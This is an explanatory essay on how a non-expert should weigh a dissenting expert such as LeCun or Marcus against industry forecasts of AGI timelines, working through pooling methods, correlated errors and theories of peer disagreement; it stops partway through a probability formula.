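# Weighing a dissenting expert against industry forecasters on AI timelines

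## What the forecasters and the sceptics claim, and what weighing them means

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that matches people across most cognitive work. An AI timeline is a forecast of when AI will reach a stated level of capability. Governments, employers and students make plans that depend on such forecasts, but very few of them can check the technical arguments, so they rely on experts, who disagree. Most leaders of the large AI companies expect AGI within a few years, and some think it has already arrived. A smaller number of recognised researchers argue that it is much further away, or that the methods behind today's systems will never produce it.

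A reader who cannot settle the technical question still has to decide how much to change their view when a prominent expert contradicts the industry. Some people side with the majority. Others give the dissenter extra attention because someone who breaks with colleagues may have noticed something they missed. A third group ignores how many experts hold each view and gives more weight to those who have forecast accurately before. All of them need a clear record of what each person has claimed, which press reports rarely provide.

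### What the company leaders expect

Demis Hassabis co-founded and now chairs the AI laboratory Google DeepMind. In Mint's August 2026 profile, *Why AI's deepest mind believes the world is about to change radically*, he expects AGI within two to three years, a shorter estimate than he gave earlier in the year. He defines AGI as a system with the full cognitive range of the human brain. Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* gives his date as 2028 or 2029.

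Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, went further on 3 September 2026, when the company released its model GPT-6 Astra. *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (Fried, 2026) reports that he told journalists he personally believes OpenAI has reached AGI, though he left users to decide whether Astra qualifies. OpenAI made no such formal claim in its launch materials, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve*. At the same briefing, Brockman called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" and a "mission concept or spiritual concept". In *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, Siegler (2026) took these remarks as a sign that the term now serves marketing. Jensen Huang, who runs the chip maker Nvidia, declared three days after the briefing that AGI had arrived.

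In an essay from early 2026, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, writes of a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". Quartz explains the image as millions of AI systems, smarter than Nobel laureates, that work at machine speed and coordinate flawlessly. Amodei also writes that AI may be only one or two years from the point where one generation of systems builds the next on its own. Tao Lin, a researcher at Anthropic who stressed that he spoke for himself, is more definite. Free Press Journal's *'All Humans Will Be Permanently Unemployable'* reports that he expects "broadly superhuman" AI, meaning systems at least as good as the best human expert in almost every field, at roughly the end of 2027.

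### What the sceptics claim

Yann LeCun did pioneering work on neural networks, the technique behind all current AI, and was chief AI scientist at Meta until he left in 2025. In February 2026 he told a summit in India that large language models, the text-trained systems behind ChatGPT and Claude, are a dead end on the way to human-level AI, and that AGI is still years away. "Dead end" and "years away" are a reporter's paraphrases in Hindustan Times' *Human race years away from artificial general intelligence*, but the article quotes his reasons. He said that an agent has to predict the consequences of its actions, that language models cannot do this, and that he sees no alternative to "world models", systems that learn how the physical world behaves. He also argued that the public text of the internet comes to about 10¹⁴ bytes, roughly what a child takes in through the eyes in four years.

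LeCun has not softened his position since. In July he was still calling for a different approach (Dina, 2026, *A toddler beats ChatGPT*). In November an Anthropic mathematician announced a proof, made with Claude, of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous open problem, and Elon Musk declared that superintelligence had arrived. LeCun replied that there were still no fully self-driving cars, although most 17-year-olds learn to drive in about 20 hours (NDTV, *AI's Mathematical Feat Sparks Superintelligence Debate Between Elon Musk, AI 'Godfather'*).

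Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and emeritus professor at New York University, has argued for over two decades that systems of this type break down when they leave the material they were trained on. In a Royal Society talk summarised by R&D World, he said that more data and computing power will not fix this. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) called Astra impressive and, according to multiple reports, a genuine advance, but denied that its test results prove AGI. He objected that Huang's claim came with "no evidence and no definitions", as quoted in Business Today's *Nvidia's Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'*. Marcus thinks Astra meets one or two of the ten criteria for AGI that he drew up with the policy researcher Miles Brundage. Diario TI's *Jensen Huang afirma que Astra de OpenAI marca la llegada* notes that this list is a proposal rather than an accepted standard.

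In none of these statements does LeCun or Marcus give a year or a probability.

### The consensus is narrower than it looks

Forecasts from people who sell no AI systems do not support the common description of company leaders who expect AGI soon as "the experts" and LeCun and Marcus as the exceptions. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict, surveyed a panel of AI experts in April and May 2026 and published the results in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. The median expert put AGI at 2050, assuming it arrives before 2100, which the median panelist gave an 80% chance. Half of 80% is 40%, so the panel's unconditional chance of AGI by 2050 is nearer 40% than 50%, though this is a rough estimate because medians from separate questions do not strictly multiply. The panel also used a demanding definition of AGI, under which AI has to beat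 a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation.

On Metaculus, a website where volunteers enter probabilities on public questions, the forecast date for general AI depends on the question. In July 2026 the median was August 2028 for "weakly general AI" and October 2032 for the "first general AI system", whose criteria include a robotics task.

The AI Futures Project, a research group known for its scenario *AI 2027*, expects far earlier dates than the panel. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario, debated Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, in November 2026 (*AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Patel 2026). Kokotajlo thinks it slightly more likely than not that AI companies will fully automate AI research in 2027. Erdil's median for full automation is 2040. A feedback loop might follow, in which AI systems improve AI so quickly that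 they surpass human experts. Kokotajlo puts the chance of this happening in the next three years at more than 50%, and Erdil puts it at 10 to 20%.

The chair of Google DeepMind expects AGI by 2029, and one of its researchers expects full automation about a decade later. These are different events, which may explain part of the gap but probably not all of it. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) conclude that people with similar training, in the same organisations and with the same data, often reach very different views on timelines even when they use the same definition. Company leaders do agree, but that agreement covers only the heads of a few firms and part of their staff.

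### What definitions do to dates

OpenAI's Charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable ...". Hassabis sets a higher bar, since "most" leaves out a good deal of what a brain can do. He has also proposed an "Einstein Test", which *'It's Soon'* (Kanchwala, 2026) mentions. To pass, a system that knew only the physics of the years before general relativity would have to come up with the theory itself. Huang has at times set a much lower bar. Earlier in 2026 he said AGI had been achieved, but R&D World reported that he meant an AI agent that makes a briefly popular app worth a billion dollars. In the same conversation he put the odds of 100,000 such agents building a company like Nvidia at zero.

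LeCun rejects the term AGI because he thinks human intelligence is itself highly specialised. He instead judges a system by how it handles a problem that nothing has prepared it for, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind's Hassabis sees humanity "in the foothills of the singularity"*. In the same article, Oriol Vinyals, who co-leads Google's Gemini models, says he would probably have called today's systems AGI if someone had shown them to him seven years ago. Musser observes in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent* that the term's meaning has shifted since it spread beyond technical papers. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, reportedly called it "a very poorly defined term" days before OpenAI's president welcomed reporters to the AGI era (Hindustan Times, *GPT-6 Astra*).

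Test scores do not supply the missing evidence. Astra scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar games without instructions, when it could keep its reasoning from one move to the next, and 62.7% under the standard conditions, which remove that memory. ARC Prize, which runs the test, said that even the higher score does not prove AGI, because the games are closed and rule-bound, unlike the world.

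The effect on dates shows most clearly in a 2023 survey of AI researchers by the research group AI Impacts. Its figures are now dated, but the gap between two of them still matters. The median date for "high-level machine intelligence", meaning machines that outperform people at every task, was 2047. For "full automation of labour" it was 2116, 69 years later. Sarma and colleagues attribute the later date to the time that economic deployment takes (language models drafted most of their RAND text, which they then checked). That explanation is doubtful, because the survey's organisers had told respondents, under both headings, to consider what is feasible and ignore adoption, and machines that can do every task can presumably do every job. So much of the gap seems to come from the wording. Sarma and colleagues also note that rephrasing the question can shift the median by ten to fifteen years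 even when the definition stays the same. Two forecasters whose dates are ten years apart may therefore hardly disagree.

### Three claims that sound like one

Reports on the sceptics tend to conflate three claims: that present methods will fail, that AGI is far off, and that its effects on the world will come slowly. A person can hold any of these without the others.

Hassabis comes close to accepting part of the claim about methods. In April 2026, Tom's Guide reports, he listed continuous learning, memory and consistent reasoning as problems that researchers still have to solve before AGI, though he expects them to do so soon. If a system built on world models reached human level in 2029, LeCun would have been right about language models and Hassabis about the date. What counts as "present methods" is also changing. According to ARC Prize's analysis, Astra wrote itself compact symbolic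 descriptions of how each game worked. Marcus, who has campaigned for symbolic world models for nearly a decade, found this "*extraordinarily* vindicating". If such a system reaches AGI, both camps will say it supports their view.

Even if AGI arrives early, its effects could be slow. Amodei, whose expectations are among the most dramatic in the industry, wrote in 2024 that intelligence "isn't magic fairy dust". TechRadar's *Quote of the day by Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* connects this line with physical bottlenecks. Lin expects superhuman AI in 2027 but adds that companies would have to build billions of robots before they could replace physical labour.

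A little arithmetic shows why the difference matters. Suppose a reader gives 40% to the claim that present methods can reach AGI at all. If they can, the reader thinks it 70% likely that they do so by the end of 2029. If they cannot, there is a 20% chance that some other approach gets there by the same date. (The numbers are invented.) The chance of AGI by the end of 2029 is then

0.40 × 0.70 + 0.60 × 0.20 = 0.28 + 0.12 = 0.40.

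If LeCun completely persuades the reader that present methods are a dead end, the first term disappears and the answer falls from 40% to 20%. How far it falls depends on the chance that another approach works, which can't be inferred from the claim that present methods are a dead end.

### From a statement to a forecast

A forecast that someone can later check has three parts: an event, a date and a probability. Few public statements have all three.

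| Speaker | Event | Date | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hassabis | AI with the full cognitive range of the brain | 2028 or 2029 | none stated |
| Brockman | AGI, with users to judge | already reached | none stated |
| Amodei | one generation of AI builds the next unaided | one to two years from early 2026 | "may be" |
| Lin | AI at the level of the best expert in almost every field | about the end of 2027 | none stated |
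| Kokotajlo | full automation of AI research | 2027 | slightly over 50% |
| Erdil | runaway feedback loop in AI research | within three years | 10 to 20% |
| Forecasting Research Institute panel | AI above the 90th-percentile professional in non-physical work | 2050 | 50%, if AGI comes before 2100 |
| LeCun | human-level AI, physical understanding included | "years away" | none stated |
| Marcus | AI that meets ten criteria | none stated | none stated |

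The reader has to fill the empty cells, and should do it openly. Hassabis's "I expect AGI within two to three years" most naturally means a probability above one half by August 2029, three years after he said it, but it could mean 55% or 90%, so the reader should calculate with both. LeCun's "years away" is harder to convert because, taken literally, it is compatible with Hassabis's three years. To treat it as a forecast, the reader has to estimate from LeCun's other statements what chance he would give to human-level AI by a specific date.

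Percentages can mislead as well. Earlier in 2026, Brockman said he was "basically 70 to 80% there" on AGI. He was describing OpenAI's progress towards AGI, not the probability of reaching it. He was far more confident about that, calling it "extremely clear" that AGI would come within the next couple of years.

### Credence, evidence and weight

A *credence* is a person's degree of belief in a claim, expressed as a probability. A reader with a credence of 40% in the claim "AGI by the end of 2029", under a fixed definition of AGI, would be indifferent between two tickets. One pays $100 if the claim comes true, and the other pays $100 if a ball drawn at random from an urn of 40 red and 60 white balls is red.

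How much new evidence should change a credence depends on the *likelihood ratio*, which is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false. Suppose a company leader announces that AGI will come by 2029. The reader thinks there was a 90% chance of hearing this if AGI is that close and a 60% chance if it is not, because company leaders tend to be optimistic. The ratio is 0.9 / 0.6 = 1.5. If the reader's credence was 40% before the announcement, the odds were 40 to 60, or 0.67. Multiplying by 1.5 gives odds of 1, or a credence of 50%. If the leader would have made the announcement in either case, the ratio is 1 and the reader's credence should not change, however eminent the leader is.

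*Log-odds* turn this multiplication into addition. The log-odds of a probability p are ln(p / (1 − p)), where ln is the natural logarithm. For 40% that is −0.41, the logarithm of the ratio 1.5 is +0.41, and the sum is 0, which corresponds to 50% as before. Two sceptics who say 1% and 2% differ by 0.70 in log-odds, while two people who say 50% and 51% differ by only 0.04, although both pairs are one percentage point apart.

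*Pooling* means combining several people's probabilities into one. Suppose one forecaster says 60% and another says 2%. The plain average is 31%. Averaging their log-odds and converting back gives 15%, because 2% is extreme on that scale and moves the result more. The choice of method can therefore halve the answer even when both forecasters get equal weight. Treating each opinion as fresh evidence is different from pooling. If a reader starts at 50% and hears 60% from two people, the average of their views is 60%. But if each of them also started at 50% and reached 60% using separate evidence, the reader should multiply the odds (1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25) and end at 69%.

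The *epistemic weight* of a statement is how far it moves the reader's final probability. To measure it, work out the result with the statement, remove the statement, work out the result again and take the difference:

weight of S = (credence with S) − (credence without S).

This weight is different from a person's share in an average. Suppose four forecasters say 60%, a fifth says 10%, and the reader takes the plain average, which is 50%. Without the dissenter it would be 60%, so the dissenter's weight is minus 10 percentage points. Without one of the majority it would be 47.5%, so each of the four has a weight of plus 2.5 points, and the dissenter has four times as much influence as any one of them despite having the same share.

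When the statement is removed, the reader still knows everything else, including what the same person has said before. So a sceptic who repeats in November what he argued in February may have an epistemic weight close to zero in November, even for a reader who trusts him completely.

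## The case for siding with the majority, and how many opinions it contains

A reader who sides with the majority counts every recognised expert once and gives nobody extra weight for being famous or for disagreeing with the rest. This takes no technical knowledge, and it keeps readers from picking the expert whose conclusion they already liked. The oldest argument for it is a theorem that the French mathematician Condorcet published in 1785.

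### Condorcet's jury theorem

Condorcet considered a group voting on a question with two possible answers, one of which is correct. He assumed that every member has the same probability of voting correctly, above one half, and that members are right or wrong independently, so learning that one of them was right leaves the others' chances unchanged. Under these assumptions, the majority of a larger group is more likely to be right than the majority of a smaller one, and its chance of being right approaches 100% as the group grows. If each member is right 60% of the time, the majority is right 65% of the time in a group of three, 75% in a group of eleven, and about 98% in a group of 101.

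A lopsided vote is much stronger evidence than a narrow one. Suppose eleven such experts, each only slightly more accurate than a coin flip, vote on whether AGI will arrive by the end of 2030, and ten say yes. A reader who started at 50% should multiply the odds by 0.6 / 0.4 = 1.5 for each yes and divide them by 1.5 for the no. The combined factor is 1.5⁹, or about 38, which gives odds of 38 to 1 and a credence of 97%.

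Experts on AI timelines do not meet the independence condition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* explains that people who never speak to each other can still make the same mistake because they read the same evidence or learned the same method. Considering only cases with the same shared evidence can restore independence, but it makes the competence condition doubtful. For example, in a trial where a convincing witness lies, each juror is more likely to be wrong than right, so adding jurors makes a wrong verdict more likely.

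Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012), who call the independence premise "notoriously violated", proved a theorem that allows for such violations. Larger groups are still more reliable than smaller ones, but their reliability levels off below 100%. The ceiling is the probability that the shared evidence points the right way, plus half the probability that it points neither way. Suppose there is a 75% chance that trends in benchmark scores and computing power point to the right answer about 2030, and a 25% chance that they point to the wrong one. Then even an enormous group of experts who rely on those trends has only a 75% chance of being right. The group's members also have to be roughly equal in competence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that a majority can become less reliable when weaker members join, which is a problem for anyone who counts all "recognised experts" equally.

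### Why errors cancel in an average

Averaging forecasts preserves the difference between 51% and 99%, which a vote would count as the same answer, and it lets errors in opposite directions partly cancel. Francis Galton reported in 1907 that visitors to a country fair guessed the weight of a slaughtered animal, and their median guess was nearly right. Cooke (2025) mentions in *Wisdom or Madness* that this may have been a crowd of experts, since many of the visitors were butchers and farmers.

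The benefit of averaging probabilities can be calculated exactly. The Brier score is the squared gap between a stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. If two forecasters say 80% and 40% and the event happens, they score 0.04 and 0.36, a mean of 0.20, while their average forecast of 60% scores 0.16. If the event does not happen, they score 0.64 and 0.16, a mean of 0.40, while the average forecast scores 0.36. The average is better by 0.04 either way, which is the variance of the two forecasts. A reader who cannot tell which expert is better should therefore expect a lower Brier score from the average than from an expert picked at random. The better of the two forecasters still beats the average, and averaging gains nothing when all the experts give the same probability.

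The gain from averaging can also be tiny in practice. Cooke examined 40 panels of at least ten experts, who estimated quantities with known true values. Averaging their best guesses lowered the mean percentage error by only 0.009 per panel, where 1 is an error as large as the true value. Errors of this kind cancel only when some experts guess too high and others too low. The averaging method mattered far more. Across 49 earlier studies, averages of best guesses had a mean error of 1,472 on the same scale. When researchers instead combined the experts' full probability distributions with equal weights and took the median, the error was 3.8.

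Readers should therefore pool forecasters' probabilities for a fixed date rather than average their predicted arrival years. If ten people say 2030 and one says 2500, the average is 2073, a year none of them predicted.

### The equal weight view of disagreement

Philosophers have reached a similar policy for two people who disagree over the same evidence. *Reflection and Disagreement* (Elga, 2006) draws on work by David Christensen to defend the "equal weight view". For example, two friends watch a horse race, and one is confident that horse A won while the other is equally confident that horse B did. If they considered each other equally good judges beforehand, each should now think their own judgment is 50% likely to be correct.

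Elga argues that anything else leads to an absurd result. Suppose it were reasonable for one friend to be 70% confident in her own answer whenever the two disagree. After a hundred disagreements, she would conclude that she had been right about 70 times and was clearly the better judge, even though nobody had checked the result of a single race and her only evidence was that they had disagreed.

The view is about *peers* because the weight you give someone's opinion depends on how likely you thought they were to be right before the dispute. For Elga, a peer is someone you think is just as likely as you to be mistaken when the two of you disagree. If you expected the other person to be right in 80% of your disagreements, you should now be 80% confident that they are right. The circumstances of the disagreement also matter. In one of Christensen's examples, two friends work out the bill for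 a modest dinner, and one gets $28 while the other gets $280. The first friend may favour her own answer because she would have said in advance that an answer that strikes her as insane is probably wrong.

Few readers have that kind of feel for AI timelines. Someone who has read company announcements for a year may find a forecast of 5% absurd, but that reaction is poor evidence about AI.

Most readers also have no considered view of their own to defend. This removes a common objection to Elga, that his view leaves a thinker's own judgment with almost no influence once there are many peers. His argument still requires these readers to decide how far they trust Hassabis and LeCun before looking at what either concluded about AGI. They cannot then trust either one less merely for contradicting the other. If nothing they knew in advance separates eleven experts, all eleven get the same weight.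 Elga cautions that his view does not in general amount to simple averaging, and that with many peers one has to consider how independently they reached their conclusions.

### Ten forecasters against one

Suppose ten industry forecasters each put the chance of AGI by the end of 2030 at 70%, one dissenter puts it at 5%, and all eleven use the same definition of AGI. A reader who weights them equally can pool the numbers in several ways.

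The median is the middle value. With the eleven forecasts in order, the sixth is 70%.

The linear average is (10 × 0.70 + 0.05) / 11 = 0.64, or 64%.

In log-odds, 70% is +0.847 and 5% is −2.944. The average is (10 × 0.847 − 2.944) / 11 = 0.503, which converts back to 62%.

Without the dissenter every method gives 70%. The dissenter's epistemic weight is therefore zero with the median, minus 6 percentage points with the linear average and minus 8 with log-odds. The methods diverge further as the dissenter becomes more extreme:

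| Dissenter's forecast | Median | Linear average | Log-odds average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 70% | 64% | 62% |
| 1% | 70% | 64% | 59% |
| 0.1% | 70% | 64% | 54% |
| 0% | 70% | 64% | 0% |

The dissenter's forecast affects the median only by falling above or below it. The linear average depends on distance in percentage points, so moving the forecast from 1% to 0.1% barely changes it. The same move is large on the log-odds scale. A single forecast of exactly 0% makes the log-odds average 0%, even if everyone else gives a high probability, so anyone who uses log-odds should first replace such forecasts with a probability slightly above 0%.

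The right method depends on what the reader thinks the experts are doing. If one of the eleven has the correct model of AI progress, and each is equally likely to be that person, the linear average is correct, because there is a 10/11 chance that the right forecast is 70% and a 1/11 chance that it is 5%. If all eleven are interpreting the same evidence with some error, averaging in log-odds makes more sense. The median is useful when some answers may be careless or strategic, but using it here means deciding in advance that the dissenter's forecast cannot change the result.

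People who follow the debate in the news hear opinions one at a time, and Easwaran, Fenton-Glynn and colleagues (2016) point out in *Updating on the Credences of Others* that the result of linear averaging then depends on the order. A reader at 50% who hears 70% and splits the difference moves to 60%, and on hearing 5% drops to about 33%. In the opposite order, the reader ends at about 49%. It is safer to collect the forecasts first and average them together.

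### The effective number of opinions

So far the ten industry forecasters have counted as ten opinions. They should count as fewer to the extent that they tend to make the same errors.

Suppose each forecast differs from the correct value by an error with variance σ², and the errors of any two forecasters have correlation r. A correlation of 0 means that the errors are unrelated, and 1 means that they are identical. The variance of the average of n forecasts contains n variances and n(n − 1) covariances of size rσ², all divided by n²:

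variance of the average = [nσ² + n(n − 1)rσ²] / n² = σ²(1 + (n − 1)r) / n.

The average of m independent forecasters has a variance of σ²/m. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent forecasters who would be as informative as the group:

effective number of opinions = n / (1 + (n − 1)r).

With ten forecasters and r = 0.6, this is 10 / 6.4, or about 1.6. Adding more forecasters hardly helps, because the number can never exceed 1/r, which is 1.67 here. In *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, Clemen and Winkler (1985) showed that, in general, a set of dependent sources is equivalent to a smaller number of independent ones, and they describe the upper bounds as "remarkably low".

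If the dissenter's errors are typically as large as each industry forecaster's but unrelated to theirs, the most accurate weighted average gives the ten forecasters a combined weight of 1.56 and the dissenter a weight of 1. In log-odds, that average is (1.56 × 0.847 − 2.944) / 2.56 = −0.63, or about 35%. Including the dissenter now lowers the estimate by 35 percentage points, compared with 8 before.

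| Correlation of errors | Effective number of the ten | Linear average | Log-odds average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 64% | 62% |
| 0.2 | 3.6 | 56% | 50% |
| 0.39 | 2.2 | 50% | 42% |
| 0.6 | 1.6 | 45% | 35% |
| 0.8 | 1.2 | 41% | 30% |
| 1 | 1 | 38% | 26% |

A modest correlation does most of the damage. The log-odds average falls below 50% once r exceeds about 0.21.

These figures give the dissenter too much weight if he shares some of the majority's errors. If his errors correlate with theirs at 0.3, and the ten's errors correlate with one another at 0.6, the result is about 40%. If his errors also correlate with theirs at 0.6, he is no more independent than the others, so all eleven deserve equal weight and the result returns to 62%. LeCun helped to develop the methods he now criticises, so he is probably not a wholly separate source, but his argument about world models still differs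 a good deal from an extrapolation of benchmark scores.

By the same arithmetic, an eleventh industry forecaster with the same correlation would raise the effective number only from 1.563 to 1.571, while an equally accurate person with unrelated errors would raise it by 1. In *How Many Forecasters Do You Really Have?*, Morrison and Schmittlein (1991) call it surprising how little an additional correlated expert usually contributes.

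### Where the correlation comes from, and how large it may be

Industry forecasters look at much the same benchmark scores and charts of computing power, and they react to each other. Huang's declaration followed Brockman's briefing and concerned the same model. Amodei and Lin work for the same company. People at the leading laboratories belong to one professional community and discuss timelines with each other.

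Forecasts can be correlated even when they are based on different evidence. In *Why Are Experts Correlated?*, Broomell and Budescu (2009) modelled experts who each combine several pieces of evidence into a forecast, and found that the correlation between the pieces of evidence was central to how correlated the forecasts were. Suppose one forecaster looks only at test scores and another only at company revenue. If scores and revenue have a correlation of 0.8, so will the two forecasts, apart from random noise, even if the forecasters have never met.

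People also choose where to work, and someone who expects AGI soon has a stronger reason to join an AI company than someone who thinks the whole approach is a dead end. As a made-up example, suppose 200 of 1,000 researchers expect AGI by 2030. If a quarter of those 200 join AI companies but only one in twenty of the other 800 does, the companies employ 50 people who expect AGI by 2030 and 40 who don't. Most of their staff then expect it by 2030, although four in five researchers do not. Nobody has to copy anyone or reason badly for this to happen, but the agreement inside the companies is still weak evidence about AGI, because people's views on AGI affected whether they joined. In reality the sorting is incomplete, as Erdil's presence at Google DeepMind shows.

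Measurements from other fields give a rough idea of how strongly forecasters' errors correlate. Broomell and Budescu report a mean correlation of 0.60 among thirteen managers and sales staff at *Time* magazine who forecast its annual advertising pages. They cite 0.76 to 0.79 in medicine and 0.82 to 0.96 in economic modelling. But these are correlations between judgments, and the formula uses correlations between errors. Good forecasters who predict many different quantities will agree simply because their forecasts are all close to the truth, so these figures probably overstate the correlation between their errors.

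Cooke avoids this by comparing each expert's forecast with the true value. In his 40 panels the mean correlation between experts was 0.39, which would make ten forecasters worth about 2.2 and put the example at 42%. None of these figures comes from forecasts of AGI, and nobody can check errors about its date until it arrives or the forecast dates pass. The correlation among company leaders could be higher, because people select themselves into the industry, or lower, because rival companies keep some of their data from each other. A value of 0.6 is therefore an assumption, and it is above Cooke's average. Repeating the calculation with 0.2 and 0.4 would show how much the result depends on it.

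A low effective number also changes who is worth asking. Broomell and Budescu describe the psychologist Robin Hogarth's finding that new members help a group more if they lower its average correlation than if they merely have the best individual accuracy. Someone who wants a better forecast may therefore learn more from a decent forecaster outside the industry than from another excellent one inside it.

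### When dependent opinions still count

The philosopher Alvin Goldman argued that a novice should be wary of siding with the majority, because experts who do not form their opinions independently may add no further evidence. A case in Barnett's *Belief Dependence* makes this plausible. A student cheats in a logic exam by looking at three classmates' answers. Anna has one answer, and Beth and Chad have the other. If Chad copied Beth, each side has only one independent answer.

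Coady (2006), in *When experts disagree*, denies that Goldman's principle holds in general and offers a qualified defence of siding with the majority. Barnett sets out an argument by Jennifer Lackey that shows why copying can carry information. If Chad checked Beth's answer before copying it, or at least checked that she is good at logic, his agreement is some evidence that she is right. His agreement adds nothing only if he would have copied anything she wrote. Similarly, an engineer who looks for flaws in a chart of AI progress before repeating its conclusion adds some evidence, while a commentator who merely passes the chart on does not.

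Good evidence also produces agreement. A hundred astronomers who use the same equations will predict the same eclipse, and if the equations were wrong, they would all be wrong. Under the formula they count as one opinion, but that opinion is reliable because the equations are excellent. Correlation removes the extra reliability that comes from numbers, but it doesn't make each expert less reliable. Defenders of the industry can therefore accept that ten forecasters count as only 1.6 opinions and still argue that their shared evidence is better than the dissenter's. If each of the ten has a third of the dissenter's error variance, their combined weight triples to about 4.7, and the log-odds average rises from 35% to about 55%. The case then depends on the quality of the evidence, and little on how many people cite it.

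Barnett gives another example, in which people use two different methods to determine a chick's sex. Millions go by the way it walks, and one person goes by its head movements. Both methods are right 90% of the time, and nobody ever misapplies them. When the methods give different answers, an onlooker should be about 50% confident in each, however many people use the more popular one. If all ten industry forecasters extend the same curves and the dissenter reasons from what language models cannot do, their disagreement is similar, though nobody knows whether the two methods are equally reliable.

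Barnett's general test is whether one could have predicted the opinion. A reader who has heard nine AI executives say that AGI is near can predict fairly well what a tenth will say, so the tenth adds little. The test applies equally to sceptics who repeat themselves.

### Separate evidence and extremizing

Averaging can also understate what the majority knows. An average can never be more extreme than the most extreme forecast in it, so ten people who say 70% always average 70%. If each of them has a different reason for saying so, the reasons together may justify a higher figure. Easwaran and colleagues call this effect synergy and propose a rule that allows for it. For two people with probabilities p and q, the new probability is

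pq / (pq + (1 − p)(1 − q)).

The rule multiplies the odds, as in the earlier case of two forecasters who reached 60% on separate evidence, so two forecasts of 70% give 0.49 / (0.49 + 0.09), or 84%. *Updating on the evidence of others* argues that laypeople can sometimes use this rule to resolve disagreements between experts. Forecasters have a simpler version called *extremizing*, in which they average the forecasts in log-odds and multiply that average by a factor above 1, which pushes the result away from 50%. With a factor of 1.5, an average of 70% becomes 78%.

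The rule is easy to misuse when people share evidence. Two people who both know that an urn contains 70 red balls out of 100 will each give a 70% chance of drawing red. Multiplying their odds gives 84%, but the chance is still 70% because they have the same evidence. Easwaran and colleagues offer the rule as a shortcut that suits some cases, and they modify it for people who share background knowledge. Company staff see systems before release, which gives them evidence that outsiders lack. But colleagues at one company see the same unreleased systems, so they share much of this evidence.

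How far to extremize therefore depends on how correlated the forecasts are. If the evidence behind each forecast is roughly normally distributed, the right factor for a group that started at 50% is its effective number of opinions. Ten independent forecasters at 70% and one dissenter at 5% then give a credence of 99.6%. With r = 0.6 among the ten, their evidence comes to 1.56 × 0.847 = 1.32 in log-odds, or 79% without the dissenter. Adding his −2.94 gives −1.62, or about 17%, well below the 35% from averaging. Extremizing therefore helps the majority only when its members have substantially separate evidence.

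The result also depends on everyone's starting probability. If the reader and all eleven experts started at 20% instead of 50%, the ten needed more evidence to reach 70% and the dissenter needed less to reach 5%. With r still at 0.6, the same calculation gives 63% instead of 17%.

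## The case for listening to the dissenter

Counting opinions ignores the reasons behind them, and one good reason can refute every opinion it applies to. In the early 1980s most doctors blamed stomach ulcers on stress and excess acid. Two Australians, Barry Marshall and Robin Warren, argued that a bacterium usually caused them. Marshall drank a culture of it in 1984 and developed an inflamed stomach, and later trials showed that antibiotics could cure most patients. The number of doctors who had held the old view, and how independently they had reached it, didn't matter because anyone with a microscope and a tissue sample could look for the bacterium.

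Readers have no equivalent of Marshall's microscope for checking whether LeCun or Marcus is right, so they need other ways to tell a dissenter who has noticed something others missed from one who is wrong.

### Goldman's five sources of evidence

In *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001), Alvin Goldman lists five kinds of evidence that a novice can use to choose between two experts:

- the arguments each expert gives, including replies to the other
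- how many other experts agree with each of them
- what people who assess experts think of them, which includes their credentials
- their interests and biases
- their track records.

Goldman doesn't expect the novice to follow the arguments in full. He suggests watching how the debate goes, since an expert who answers every objection is probably in a better position than one who ignores them. But a quick and confident debater can do this without being right, and most public disputes about AI consist of short posts that nobody answers at length. Occasionally a novice can follow the argument itself. For example, LeCun's comparison of self-driving cars with teenage drivers is a fair reply to Musk's claim that superintelligence has arrived, though it doesn't show how long the gap between AI and human abilities will last.

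Agreement among other experts is weak evidence if they make the same errors. Credentials don't settle the matter either, since LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, and Hassabis shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. Both sides also have a stake in the debate, because company leaders gain from short timelines and LeCun co-founded a company that builds world models. Goldman thinks track records may be the novice's best evidence, because novices can check some predictions themselves, such as an astronomer's prediction of an eclipse. Nobody has a track record of predicting AGI, so readers have to judge the experts by their narrower predictions.

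Four of these five kinds of evidence are about the expert or who agrees with them. They can make a reader trust LeCun as much as Hassabis, but they rarely justify trusting him more than ten people like Hassabis, and only his arguments could justify that.

### The right-reasons view

Under Elga's equal weight view, two peers who disagree should meet in the middle. The philosopher Thomas Kelly rejected this in *The Epistemic Significance of Disagreement* (2005). He argued for what philosophers call the right-reasons view, that if two people have the same evidence and one reasoned correctly from it, that person need not change their mind just because the other made a mistake.

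Suppose the evidence supports a 20% chance of AGI by 2030, but two people misread it and say 70% and 90%. If they split the difference, the equal weight view makes 80% seem reasonable for both, although nothing in the evidence supports it. Kelly's view avoids this result by keeping the original evidence in the calculation. In later work he accepted that a peer's opinion is itself evidence and can require some change in one's estimate, but he maintained that it has to be weighed together with the original evidence.

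On Kelly's view, LeCun may be justified in holding his position against most of the industry, and his refusal to compromise is not a sign of irrationality. But a reader who cannot tell which side reasoned correctly cannot apply this view directly, since both sides believe they did.

Such a reader can still put a probability on it. Take the earlier example, in which ten forecasters say 70% and one dissenter says 5%, and suppose that either the ten or the dissenter read the evidence correctly. If the chance that it was the dissenter is w, the reader's credence should be

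(1 − w) × 0.70 + w × 0.05 = 0.70 − 0.65w.

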